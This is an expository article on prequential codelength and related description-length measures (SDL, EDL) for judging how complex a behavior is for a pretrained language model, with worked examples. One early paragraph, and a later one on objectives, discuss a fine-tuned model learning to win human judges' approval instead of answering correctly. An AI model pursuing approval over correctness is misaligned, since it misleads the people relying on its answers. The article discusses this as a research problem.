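# Prequential codelength as a measure of how complex a behavior is for a pretrained model

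## Why measure complexity relative to a pretrained model

Prequential codelength is the number of bits a sender needs to convey the outputs of a set of examples to a receiver who already has the inputs. Both start from the same model and update it after each output arrives, so later outputs usually take fewer bits than earlier ones. The idea comes from statistics and information theory. For a large language model, it measures how complex a new behavior is for that particular model. A behavior here means a mapping from inputs to outputs, such as replying in French or sorting film reviews into favorable and unfavorable. In practice, a distribution of example input-output pairs specifies the behavior.

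Developers build language models in two broad stages. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, its billions of internal numbers, until it predicts the next word or word fragment well across trillions of words of text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a far smaller set of examples, which developers choose to instill a particular behavior. Many different mappings from inputs to outputs almost always fit those examples equally well but give different outputs elsewhere, so something besides the examples must determine which one the model learns.

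A common proposal is that simplicity determines which solution training finds. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes a tendency of neural network training to find solutions that encode simple functions. If training favors simple solutions, we need to ask which behaviors are simple for a model that already knows a great deal. They may differ sharply from those that look simple without that knowledge.

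Developers often fine-tune a model on human judgments of its outputs, but human judges make mistakes, so the model can learn to produce what looks good to them instead of what they wanted. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on correcting such errors, says some developers hope the feedback is accurate enough that the intended behavior is the simplest one that fits it, especially for a pretrained model. The paper presents this idea as a conjecture, and supports it by citing experiments in which strong models trained on labels from weaker ones corrected some of the weaker models' errors. Testing the conjecture requires a way to compare how simple the intended behavior and its alternatives are for a particular model.

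We can measure how many bits it takes to encode a behavior without assuming that training tends to produce behaviors that take fewer bits. Whether it does has to be tested by experiment. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues that classical learning theory proves a link between the simplicity of a whole class of models and good performance on new data. According to the paper, recent explanations of deep learning appeal instead to the simplicity of one individual trained model, for which no comparable theorem exists, so they rely on the familiar word "simplicity" where the classical explanations had a theorem. The paper is about why networks generalize rather than which solution training finds, but its warning applies here too.

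### Loss as a codelength

A language model assigns a probability to every possible output. In information theory, any such set of probabilities defines a code in which likelier outputs have shorter codewords. An output with probability $P$ takes $-\log_2 P$ bits, so an output with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 takes 2 bits, and one with probability 1/1024 takes 10.

Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, uses a counting argument to motivate the rule that an outcome with probability p gets a codeword of −log₂ p bits. Short codewords are scarce, since only two binary strings have length 1 and only four have length 2. Large probabilities are scarce too. Because probabilities sum to one, at most two outcomes can have probability 1/2 or more, and at most four can have 1/4 or more. The Kraft inequality makes this match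 between codeword lengths and probabilities exact, apart from rounding up to whole bits. Rounding adds at most one bit in total if the sender encodes a long message as a single unit, so theorists ignore it and allow fractional lengths. An output with probability 0.9 therefore takes about 0.15 bits.

Training minimizes the same quantity. The loss on an example is the negative log probability that the model gives the correct output. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) identifies this loss with the length of the output under a code built from the model's own predictions. The length is in nats if the logarithm is natural, and dividing by $\ln 2$ (about 0.693) converts it to bits. Losses add across examples, so three correct outputs with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 have a total length of 5 bits, the same length that their joint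 probability of 1/32 gives.

The total loss over a dataset is therefore the length of a message, but only if the sender and receiver already share the model. If the model had memorized every output, the message would have almost zero length because the information would all be in the model, so any account of complexity has to include the model's own complexity somewhere.

### Kolmogorov complexity and its conditional form

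The most general measure that counts everything is the length of a computer program. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object $x$, written $K(x)$, is the number of bits in the shortest program that prints $x$ and then halts. Grünwald illustrates it with strings of 10,000 binary digits. A one-line loop can print a string made of 2,500 copies of 0001. For a string that records the tosses of a fair coin, the shortest program almost certainly does little more than quote the string in full, and the chance that any program is more than 20 bits shorter than the string is below one in a million. A random string in which zeros outnumber ones four to one falls in between, at roughly 7,200 bits.

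For any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest programs for the same data differ in length by at most a constant that does not depend on the data. The choice of language therefore matters little for long strings, but for short ones the constant can outweigh the differences being compared. Grünwald gives this as one reason why the definition is of little direct use in practice. The other reason is that no algorithm can find the shortest program for every input. A program that produces the data shows only that the complexity is at most the program's length, because a shorter program may exist.

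A string's complexity depends on what the receiver already has. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) defines the conditional complexity $K(x|y)$ as the length of the shortest program that takes $y$ as input and outputs $x$. Let $x$ be the string of 10,000 coin tosses and $y$ the same string with every digit flipped. Then $K(x)$ is about 10,000 bits, while $K(x|y)$ is the length of an instruction to flip the digits back. A pretrained model can serve as $y$, and it contains an unusual amount of information.

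### Model cost plus data cost

Statisticians needed something they could compute. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, keeps the idea of a shortest description but restricts the language. In its original two-part form it selects the hypothesis $H$ that minimizes

$$L(H) + L(D|H),$$

where $L(H)$ is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and $L(D|H)$ is the number of bits that describe the data $D$ with its help. Grünwald's standard example is fitting a curve to scattered points. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors, which the data part must then spell out. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point and leaves no errors, at the price of a long list of coefficients. The smallest total usually belongs to a fairly simple curve with a good but imperfect fit. Grünwald defends the preference as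 a strategy for learning from small samples. It does not rest on a belief that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true.

The weakness of $L(H)$ is its dependence on the code. The same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another, so a statistician who picks the code freely can make almost any hypothesis look simple. Later versions of the principle are designed to remove that freedom. For a pretrained model, though, we are interested in this dependence. Marty and colleagues write the description length of a hypothesis with a subscript for the learner, which is the starting model together with its full training procedure. They do this because a learner's prior knowledge can shorten the description of some hypotheses and not others.

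They apply the sum to a familiar failure in image recognition. A network has to sort photographs into water birds and land birds, and the background usually predicts the right answer. A rule's expected total codelength is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, plus the number of examples times the extra bits it uses on each one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the background rule takes 100 bits to describe and uses 0.5 extra bits per photograph, while a rule based on the birds' anatomy takes 600 bits and uses 0.1. The background rule has the shorter total up to 1,250 photographs, and the anatomical rule has the shorter total beyond that. Now suppose that pretraining has already supplied the concepts of beak and webbed foot, so the anatomical rule takes only 200 bits to describe. This change in the learner's starting point lowers the crossover to 250 photographs, even though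 the data and the two rules are the same.

### What conditioning does to "answer in French"

A program written from scratch to answer every question in French would have to contain French vocabulary, noun genders, verb conjugations and syntax, as well as whatever it needed to answer the questions. A model that already writes French and follows instructions may need only the instruction "Answer in French", which is 16 characters, or 128 bits at eight bits per character.

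Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured a similar example in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define task complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance on a task. In the conditional version, the program can use a pretrained model's weights without counting them toward its length. They tested English-to-French translation with Olmo3-7B, an open language model, and scored it by BLEU, which compares a translation with a human reference. The pretrained model scored 22.63, and a program of 3,992 bits (about 500 bytes) raised the score to 34.43. That length includes the script but not standard software libraries. A script that only runs the unadapted model takes 2,952 bits. By comparison, the model's main pretraining stage used about 23.7 terabytes of text.

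Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not measure the other half of the comparison, the complexity of French translation without a model. That would require finding the shortest translation program anyone could write from scratch, which they say is difficult. It seems safe to assume that this program would be far longer than 500 bytes. The model's weights contain the rest of the information, so a sender who also had to transmit them would save little or nothing.

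Some behaviors take about as many bits to describe with a pretrained model as without one. If coin tosses decide the yes-or-no answers to 1,000 arbitrary questions, reproducing those answers takes about 1,000 bits with or without a language model, because pretraining provides no information about the tosses.

Low conditional complexity also doesn't guarantee that a model can easily learn a behavior through fine-tuning. Conditioning on a model can never raise task complexity, since a program can ignore the model. For example, spelling the input backwards takes one line of code, so its conditional complexity is low for every model. But fine-tuning has to produce the behavior by adjusting the network's existing parameters, and the adjustment may be large or difficult even when the program is short. A measure of how simple a behavior is for a learner therefore has to take the learning process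 into account.

### Dataset, behavior and objective

Talk of "simple solutions" tends to run together the complexity of a dataset, of a behavior and of the objective behind a behavior.

The coin-toss answers separate dataset from behavior. As a dataset they are about as complex as 1,000 yes-or-no answers can be. The process that produced them is trivial to describe: say yes or no with equal probability. Elmoznino and colleagues express the split for a sufficiently large dataset as

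$$K(D) = K(p) - \log_2 p(D),$$

where $K(p)$ is the complexity of the distribution that generated the data and the remaining term is the cost of the particular draws. For the coin tosses nearly everything falls in the remaining term. Donoway and colleagues make a matching point about training: a model that trains on random labels absorbs almost no structure that helps it predict new ones, however many bits the labels took to send. A dataset can also be far simpler than the behavior it samples. Twenty short replies in French take few bits to write down, and they contain only a sliver of the language. The dataset's cost keeps growing as examples accumulate, too, while the behavior stays the same, so a raw total of bits cannot serve as the complexity of a behavior until someone has separated out the noise.

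The objective behind a behavior is what the system's outputs serve to bring about, if the system has any such aim. Suppose developers reward a model whenever a human judge approves of its answer. Two objectives that fit this reward are answering correctly and winning the judge's approval. Both call for the same output on every question where the judge is right. A codelength depends only on the probabilities that the model gives to outputs, so it cannot be used to distinguish the objectives on those questions. They call for different outputs where the judge errs, which is the case that worries the developers in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. One objective can also produce different behaviors. For example, the aim of winning approval produces French for a judge who reads French and English for one who does not. A short codelength for a behavior therefore leaves open which objective lies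 behind it, and whether anyone can infer objectives from behavior at all is a harder question.

We can instead measure the complexity of the behavior relative to the learner. One candidate is the prequential codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit the examples when a model trained on the earlier ones encodes each new one. This doesn't require choosing a code for hypotheses. The other is examples to threshold, the size of the smallest training set with which the learner reaches a chosen loss or accuracy.

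## How the prequential code works

The prequential codelength is the length of a message from a sender to a receiver, whom Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, call Alice and Bob. Alice has a list of examples, each with an input and its correct output, or label. Bob has the same inputs in the same order but none of the labels. In the version that Donoway and colleagues set out for fine-tuning, both also have identical copies of the pretrained model. They have agreed on the full training procedure, including the optimizer (the rule that uses the loss to update the parameters), the learning rate and the random seed.

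They go through the examples one at a time:

1. Both run the current model on the next input and get the same probabilities for the possible labels.
2. Alice encodes the correct label with the code that these probabilities define, and sends it.
3. Bob, who can build the same code, decodes the label.
4. Both train their copy of the model on that input and label, which leaves them with identical updated models.

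By the end, Bob has every label and a copy of Alice's trained model, although she never sent him any of its parameters. Sending a large model's parameters directly could take billions of bits.

Write $\theta_0$ for the parameters of the starting model, $A$ for the training procedure, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the $i$-th input and label. The length of Alice's message is

$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \theta_i = A(\theta_{i-1}, x_i, y_i).$$

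Each term is the model's loss on an example just before it trains on that example. If Alice trained on the label before encoding it, her message would be shorter, but Bob could not decode it because he would need the label to build the same model.

Researchers compute the codelength by running the training once and adding up the losses, without sending a message. In a real transmission, tiny numerical differences between two computers could make the two copies of the model diverge until Bob decoded nonsense, but this doesn't affect the theoretical length.

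### A worked example with eight labels

Suppose the inputs are eight film reviews, and the label is "yes" for an unfavorable review and "no" for a favorable one. The starting model leans towards the opposite convention, so it gives the first correct label a probability of only 1/4. Training corrects this. With invented probabilities, the message builds up as follows:

| Label | Probability of the correct label | Bits | Running total |
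|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 0.32 | 4.32 |
| 5 | 4/5 | 0.32 | 4.64 |
| 6 | 9/10 | 0.15 | 4.80 |
| 7 | 9/10 | 0.15 | 4.95 |
| 8 | 9/10 | 0.15 | 5.10 |

The total is about 5.1 bits. Without a model, Alice would use a uniform code, which treats both labels as equally likely and takes 1 bit per label, or 8 bits in total. With the starting model, the first label takes more than 1 bit, and Alice's running total doesn't drop below the uniform code's until the fifth label.

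Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, lets a label take 0.15 bits. Alice starts with the interval from 0 to 1. For each label, she keeps a fraction of the current interval equal to the correct label's probability, so the first label leaves a quarter of the interval and the second leaves half of that quarter. After eight labels, the interval is about 0.029 wide, which is the product of the eight probabilities. Multiples of 1/64 are about 0.016 apart, so at least one falls inside the interval, and Alice can send it as six binary digits. Bob starts from the same interval and checks which label's portion contains her number. He then updates his model and repeats the step on the smaller interval.

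### The area under the loss-data curve

A loss-data curve plots a model's average loss on held-out examples, which it has not trained on, against the number of training examples. When Alice encodes the $i$-th label, the model has trained on $i-1$ examples and the $i$-th is still new to it. If all the examples come independently from the same distribution, the $i$-th is equivalent to a held-out example, and its expected loss is the height of the curve at $i-1$. Donoway and colleagues use this to show that

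$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{preq}}] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}[L(\theta_{i-1})],$$

where $L(\theta)$ is the expected loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on a new example. Each term is a bar one example wide, and together the bars fill the area under the loss-data curve from 0 to $n$.

Suppose the held-out loss is 1 bit per example for the first 100 examples, 0.5 bits for the next 300 and 0.2 bits for the last 600. The expected codelength is 100 + 150 + 120 = 370 bits. If a different starting model reaches 0.2 bits after only 100 examples, its expected codelength is 280 bits, even though both models finish with the same loss. The codelength also includes the loss that remains at the end, so researchers have to subtract a noise floor before attributing the rest to the behavior.

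The equation describes an average over many random datasets. A single run gives only a noisy estimate of this average, because each example contributes one loss. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the variance, particularly for small datasets. The match with the curve also fails if the examples are sorted, for instance from easy to hard, because the next example is then no longer typical.

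### Retraining in blocks

Alice and Bob can use any training procedure that Bob can repeat. After each label, they can either make one small update or retrain the starting model on everything sent so far. Full retraining usually makes better use of the data but takes far more compute. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images, so retraining after every label but the last would take 59,999 training runs. With a single pass through the data in each run, that would mean processing about 1.8 billion images.

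Blier and Ollivier retrained at only 13 dataset sizes, 8, 16, 32 and so on up to 32,768. They used each trained model to encode all the labels up to the next size. A single pass at each of these sizes covers 65,528 images in total, barely more than the dataset itself. If $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$ are the block boundaries, $K$ is the number of possible labels and $\hat\theta_s$ is the model trained on the first $t_s$ examples, the codelength is

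$$L_{\text{block}} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{s=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{i=t_s+1}^{t_{s+1}} -\log_2 p_{\hat\theta_s}(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The first term is the cost of sending the first block with a uniform code.

Working in blocks normally lengthens the message, because the model that encodes the end of a block has not trained on its start. In the film review example, suppose Alice and Bob retrain only after labels 1, 2 and 4, and each model gives the same probability to every correct label in its block. The fourth label then takes 1 bit instead of 0.32, the last four take 0.32 bits each, and the total rises from 5.1 to 6.3 bits. On the graph, a staircase replaces the loss-data curve and lies above it. Bob can still decode the longer message, so it is a valid code.

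Block sizes usually double because most of the improvement comes early. Marty and colleagues justify exponentially growing blocks by noting that loss tends to change linearly with the logarithm of the amount of data. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) sets the first boundary at 0.1 percent of the dataset and roughly doubles it until it reaches 100 percent. Even with blocks, the computation required can be a constraint. Marty and colleagues kept to small networks and 32-by-32-pixel images because every point on their curves required training a network from scratch to convergence.

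### Reading the codelength from a training log

Fine-tuning allows a method that takes much less compute. Training software processes examples in small groups called batches, and it computes the loss on each batch before updating the parameters. During the first epoch, or first pass through the data, every batch is new to the model. The sum of the first-epoch losses is therefore a prequential codelength in which the model encodes each whole batch before updating on it. Donoway and colleagues use this single-pass version, which needs no training beyond the fine-tuning run.

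Training code usually logs the average loss in nats per token. To get the codelength in bits, the researcher multiplies this average by the number of output tokens (the words or word fragments that the model predicts) and divides by $\ln 2$. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 replies of 10 tokens each, and the average first-epoch loss is 0.35 nats per token. The codelength is 10,000 × 0.35 = 3,500 nats, or about 5,050 bits.

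Codelengths from the two procedures aren't directly comparable, because the procedures effectively measure different learners. The block-wise version may train the model on the earlier examples dozens of times before it encodes the next block, while the single-pass version makes one update per batch.

### Why later epochs do not count

Fine-tuning often runs for several epochs, and the log includes losses from all of them. Only the first-epoch losses count toward the codelength. Bob has every label by the end of that epoch, so adding later losses would count labels that Alice has already sent.

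Using later losses instead of first-epoch losses would be a worse mistake, because by then the model may have memorized the labels. Blier and Ollivier cite earlier experiments in which image classifiers reached 100 percent accuracy on training images with random labels. A network's loss on labels it has memorized can be close to zero, so if that loss were a codelength, random labels would take almost no bits to send. But as with the coin tosses in the previous section, there is almost never a program that shortens random labels by even 20 bits, and Blier and Ollivier prove this for any number of classes.

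Alice and Bob can train for as many epochs as they like on the labels sent so far, and the block-wise version relies on this. Each label must enter the sum only once, with a loss from a model that has not yet trained on it.

### Encoding the first labels

At the start, Alice and Bob have no labels to train on, so they need another way to encode the first block. Voita and Titov train probes, which are small classifiers that predict a label from a larger model's internal representations. A new probe has random parameters, so its first predictions contain no information about the labels, and any confident ones will often be wrong. Voita and Titov avoid this risk by using a uniform code for the first block, which takes exactly $\log_2 K$ bits per label. Marty and colleagues instead encode the first block with the untrained network. Bob can decode it because he can generate the same random parameters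 from the seed, but there is no reason to expect this code to be shorter than the uniform one.

A pretrained language model can already make useful predictions before fine-tuning, and encoding the first block with a uniform code would make no use of those predictions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a uniform code takes 15.6 bits per token, or about 312 bits for a 20-token reply in French. A pretrained model that already writes French may need only a small fraction of that, especially after the first few words have made the language clear.

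### An upper bound on conditional Kolmogorov complexity

We can turn Alice's message into a computer program. The program contains the message, the training code with its settings and seed, and a decoder. It takes the inputs and the starting model, repeats Bob's steps and prints the labels. The shortest program that does this job can't be longer, so

$$K(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n}, \theta_0) \le L_{\text{preq}} + C,$$

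where $y_{1:n}$ and $x_{1:n}$ are all the labels and inputs, and $C$ is the length of everything in the program except the message, plus a few bits for rounding. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, give the corresponding bound for a fixed model: the shortest description of a dataset, given the model, is no longer than the model's total loss on it. The prequential bound follows from the same reasoning, except that the program must also include the training code so that it can rebuild the model at each step.

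Marty and colleagues point out that the bound also covers the trained model, because Bob ends up with it without needing any extra bits. Fine-tuning may change billions of parameters, but given the starting model and the inputs, the new values take at most $L_{\text{preq}} + C$ bits to describe.

The bound is of little use for a small dataset because $C$ dominates it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured 2,952 bits for a script that only ran an unadapted language model. A program that quotes the eight labels from the film reviews would be far shorter than any program that trains a model to predict them. When researchers compare two behaviors with the same learner, however, $C$ is the same for both and cancels in the difference between the bounds.

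A long codelength also doesn't show that the labels are complex. A pseudorandom number generator, written as a program of a few thousand bits, could produce a million labels that look like coin tosses. A neural network trained on those labels would almost certainly find no pattern in them, so the codelength would stay near a million bits. For the same reason, a behavior with a shorter codelength than another doesn't necessarily have lower Kolmogorov complexity. The comparison shows which behavior this learner can encode in fewer bits.

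### Dawid, Rissanen and the statistical origins

The word "prequential" combines "predictive" and "sequential". Blier and Ollivier take it from the statistician A. P. Dawid, who presented the prequential approach in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* in 1984. They describe the approach in terms of prediction strategies, rules for predicting each observation from the ones before it. Voita and Titov credit the code to a 1984 paper by Jorma Rissanen, and Donoway and colleagues also connect it with his 1978 work on minimum description length.

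The prequential code doesn't require a neural network. *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression* (2020) describes two classical prediction strategies, including the Bayesian mixture code. Suppose a coin lands heads eight times in a row. The Bayesian mixture code predicts each toss by averaging over every possible bias of the coin, with more weight on biases that fit the tosses so far. If all biases are equally plausible at the start, it gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss, 2/3 on the second, and so on up to 8/9 on the eighth. The product of these probabilities is 1/9, so the sequence takes about 3.2 bits to encode.

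The maximum likelihood plug-in code predicts each toss with the bias that best fits the earlier tosses. After one head, the best fit is a coin that always lands heads. The next seven heads then take no bits, but a tail would have zero probability and therefore an infinite codelength. Neural networks can have a milder form of this problem when they train on a handful of examples and become too confident.

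### Two-part and variational codes

In the two-part code from the previous section, when the hypothesis is a neural network, Alice sends the trained parameters first and then the labels. The obvious way is to write each parameter at its usual precision of 32 bits, so a network with a million parameters takes 32 million bits. Blier and Ollivier compare this with the 166,000 bits that a uniform code needs for all the training labels of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. The two-part message is about 200 times longer than one that uses no model.

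Alice can do better by training only within a small random subspace of the parameter space, which Bob can generate from a shared seed. For a small network on MNIST, 290 numbers are enough to reach 90 percent accuracy. At 32 bits each, they take 9,280 bits, and Alice needs additional bits to send the labels.

A variational code saves bits by not specifying the parameters exactly. Alice and Bob first agree on a prior $\alpha$, a probability distribution over parameter settings. Alice then chooses a distribution $\beta$ that concentrates on settings that predict the labels well. The codelength is

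$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}[L_\theta] + \text{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha),$$

where $L_\theta$ is the number of bits that a model with parameters $\theta$ needs for all the labels. The first term is therefore the average cost of the labels. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the number of bits needed to narrow the prior down to $\beta$. Suppose the prior for one parameter is uniform over a range of width 16. If only a range of width 1 predicts the labels well, the parameter costs $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. If any value in a range of width 4 works equally well, it costs 2 bits.

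The bits-back argument explains why Alice needs so few bits for the parameters, even though she has to tell Bob one particular setting drawn from $\beta$. She lets another message, one that she wants to send anyway, determine which setting she draws. Once Bob has decoded the labels, he can work out $\beta$ himself and recover the other message from the setting she drew. Subtracting that message's bits from those used to send the parameters leaves, on average, the divergence.

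Choosing a prior is still difficult. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) describes the choice as seemingly arbitrary for both two-part and variational codes. The paper proposes variational codes designed to address this, and proves that a family of them exists for Transformer encoders whose codelengths are optimal in the limit. A natural prior for a pretrained model would be centered on the pretrained parameters, but its width would still be a choice. The prequential code has no separate prior to choose, although its length depends on the training procedure. It is also easier to implement because, as Voita and Titov point out, it works with an ordinary probe and its usual training, while the variational code requires a different kind of probe and loss function.

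### Blier and Ollivier's comparison

Blier and Ollivier asked whether deep networks compress their training labels once the bits needed to describe the network are counted. Networks often have far more parameters than training examples, which seems to conflict with the idea that good models give short descriptions. They calculated codelengths for the labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10 using networks that started from random parameters. For the variational and prequential codes, they tried several networks and reported the one with the shortest code. Codelengths below are in thousands of bits.

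| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part, 32 bits per parameter | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Two-part, compressed network | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Variational | 24.1 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 45.3 |
| Prequential with switching | 4.05 | 34.6 |

The two-part figures are lower bounds taken from other researchers' networks, and they include only the parameters. For the variational code on MNIST, the paper reports 24.1 in its text and one table, but 22.2 in another table. The difference is too small to affect the comparison.

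On MNIST, the prequential code used about 0.07 bits per label, compared with 3.32 for the uniform code. The network had eight convolutional layers and classified 99.5 percent of the test images correctly. On CIFAR-10, the best network reached 93.3 percent accuracy and used about 0.9 bits per label. The variational code compressed the labels less well, even though variational training directly minimizes the variational codelength, and the best variational models were also less accurate.

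Classical theory gave no reason to expect such a gap. Under strong assumptions, two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes all approach the same length, with a penalty of $\frac{d}{2}\log_2 n$ bits for a model with $d$ parameters. For a million parameters and 60,000 examples, the penalty would be about 7.9 million bits, roughly 2,000 times the length of the prequential message on MNIST. Deep networks don't meet these assumptions, so their number of parameters is a poor guide to how many bits they need. Blier and Ollivier could not determine why the variational code was so much longer. They suggest that the optimization may have been imperfect, or that the simple distributions they used for $\beta$ could not describe the good parameter settings well. They think the prior is an unlikely cause, because several priors gave similar results.

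One weakness of the prequential code is that a large network trained on very few examples can predict worse than chance, and these early losses stay in the total. On CIFAR-10, the best network's codelength per label dropped below the uniform code's after about 1,000 examples, but its total codelength did so only after about 5,000. Statisticians call this delay the catch-up phenomenon. To reduce it, Alice can switch between models, using whichever available model encodes each block best and telling Bob which one she chose. Switching among several models reduced the CIFAR-10 codelength from 45,300 to 34,600 bits.

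A simpler variant uses one network and switches between versions of it that have trained for different numbers of epochs. This gave a codelength of 34,900 bits on CIFAR-10. Specifying which of ten versions to use adds about 3.3 bits per block. Alice and Bob can also include the version with no training. For a pretrained model, this would let them use the original predictions until they have enough examples to improve on them.

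## Separating the cost of the behavior from noise in the examples

Most real examples contain some noise that no model can predict. Two people may label the same film review differently, and there are usually many good ways to answer a question in French. The noise floor is the loss per example that remains for the best possible predictor. When it is above zero, the prequential codelength keeps growing as new examples arrive.

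The loss-data curve from the previous section falls from 1 bit per example to 0.5 bits after 100 examples and 0.2 bits after 400. If 0.2 bits is the noise floor, the learner stops improving after 400 examples, but the codelength keeps growing, from 370 bits for 1,000 examples to 2,170 bits for 10,000 and about 200,000 bits for a million. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, object to using the total codelength as a measure because it depends on the size of the dataset.

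Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, split the expected codelength into two terms. For labels with known inputs, the split is

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{preq}}] = nH + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p_{\theta_{i-1}})\big],$$

where $p^*$ is the true distribution of labels and $H$ is its entropy per example, which is the noise floor. The divergence in the second term is the number of extra bits that Alice uses because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. In the example, 1,000 labels take 200 bits of noise and 170 bits of extra cost. Nobody can read $H$ from a training log, so researchers have to subtract an estimate of it.

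### Subtracting the final model's loss on the training examples

One estimate uses the trained model itself. If $\theta^*$ stands for its parameters, the corrected length is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[-\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i \mid x_i) + \log_2 p_{\theta^*}(y_i \mid x_i)\big].$$

Alice's message gives Bob both the labels and the trained model. If Bob already had the trained model, she could send the same labels in fewer bits. In the formula, the difference is the part of the message length due to the model, and Marty and colleagues use it to estimate the description length of a trained network. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls the difference the regret of the prequential code. According to the paper, the regret should be at least zero under any reasonable training procedure, because the final model has trained on all the labels and should fit them at least as well as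 the earlier models did.

The corrected length is only an estimate, because no message of that length lets Bob rebuild the model. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains why it can be wrong. If complexity is the length of the shortest program, the complexity of the model equals the complexity of the model and labels together, minus the complexity of the labels given the model, up to a small constant. Real codes give only upper bounds on both quantities, and the difference between two upper bounds can be higher or lower than the true difference. Suppose the true values are 900 and 600 bits, so the model takes 300. If the codes give 1,000 and 800 bits, the estimate is 200, which is too low. Even if a program of the estimated length exists, it may take far longer to run than the original training.

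Memorization causes a more practical problem. Suppose a model gives probability 1/2 to each of 1,000 coin-toss labels during the first epoch, then trains for many more epochs until it has memorized them. The codelength is 1,000 bits and the final model's loss on those labels is close to zero, so the corrected length is also close to 1,000 bits. This is a fair estimate of how much the model now stores, but it isn't a useful measure of a behavior's complexity, because the model predicts the next toss no better than before.

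### Surplus description length

Whitney and colleagues instead choose the target loss in advance. Their surplus description length, or SDL, is the area between the loss-data curve and a horizontal line at the chosen loss $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{SDL}_\varepsilon = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[L(\theta_{i-1})] - \varepsilon\big).$$

The sum covers an endless stream of examples, but if the loss never rises above $\varepsilon$ after reaching it, the later terms are all zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the curve above gives 80 bits for the first 100 examples and 90 bits for the next 300, so the total is 170 bits however many more examples follow. Raising the target loss to 0.5 bits reduces the SDL to 50 bits, so SDL values are comparable only if they use the same target.

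The target can't be below the noise floor, because the loss would never reach it. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, every example after the 400th adds another 0.1 bits, so the sum grows without limit. After 1,000 examples it is 270 bits, which a researcher can report only as a lower bound because the loss has not reached the target. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the full dataset and using its validation loss (its loss on held-out examples) as the target, which guarantees that at least one learner can reach it. The target also defines ε sample complexity, the number of examples needed to reach it, which the next section compares with codelength.

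### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues designed excess description length, or EDL, for fine-tuning, where examples are limited and the lowest achievable loss is usually unknown. It subtracts the final model's average loss on held-out test examples:

$$\text{EDL} = L_{\text{preq}} - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[-\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i \mid x_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\big].$$

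A researcher needs only the first-epoch training losses and one evaluation after training. If fine-tuning continues for several epochs, $\theta^*$ is the model at the end of the last one.

In the film review example, Alice sent eight labels in 5.10 bits. Suppose the final model gives the correct label a probability of 9/10 on every test review, so its test loss is 0.152 bits. Then

$$\text{EDL} = 5.10 - 8 \times 0.152 \approx 3.9 \text{ bits}.$$

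The first three labels account for about 3.5 of these bits, because the model still gave the wrong convention a higher probability or gave both conventions about the same probability. The fourth and fifth add about 0.17 bits each. The last three add nothing because the model already predicted them as well as the final model does.

Measuring the final model's loss on test examples prevents memorized labels from counting as learned behavior. In the coin-toss example, the test loss is at least 1 bit per label, however well the model has memorized the training labels, so EDL is at most zero. Subtracting the training loss instead would give almost 1,000 bits.

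### How EDL relates to SDL

To compare the two measures, Donoway and colleagues use a version of SDL that stops after $n$ examples and takes as its target $L^*$, the lowest expected loss that any setting of the model's parameters can reach:

$$\text{SDL} = L_{\text{preq}} - nL^*.$$

Adding and subtracting $nL^*$ in the definition of EDL gives

$$\text{EDL} = (L_{\text{preq}} - nL^*) + nL^* - nL_{\text{test}}(\theta^*) = \text{SDL} + n\big(L^* - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\big).$$

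The final model's expected loss can't be lower than $L^*$, so EDL can't exceed SDL except through sampling error in the test loss.

SDL and EDL can differ greatly if training stops early. Suppose a researcher stops after 300 examples on the curve above, when the loss is 0.5 bits per example. The codelength is 200 bits, so SDL is 200 − 60 = 140 bits and EDL is 200 − 150 = 50 bits. With 1,000 examples, the final loss is 0.2 bits and both measures give 170 bits. EDL therefore depends on dataset size until the learner reaches its best loss, and the 50-bit EDL at 300 examples understates the information needed to learn the whole behavior.

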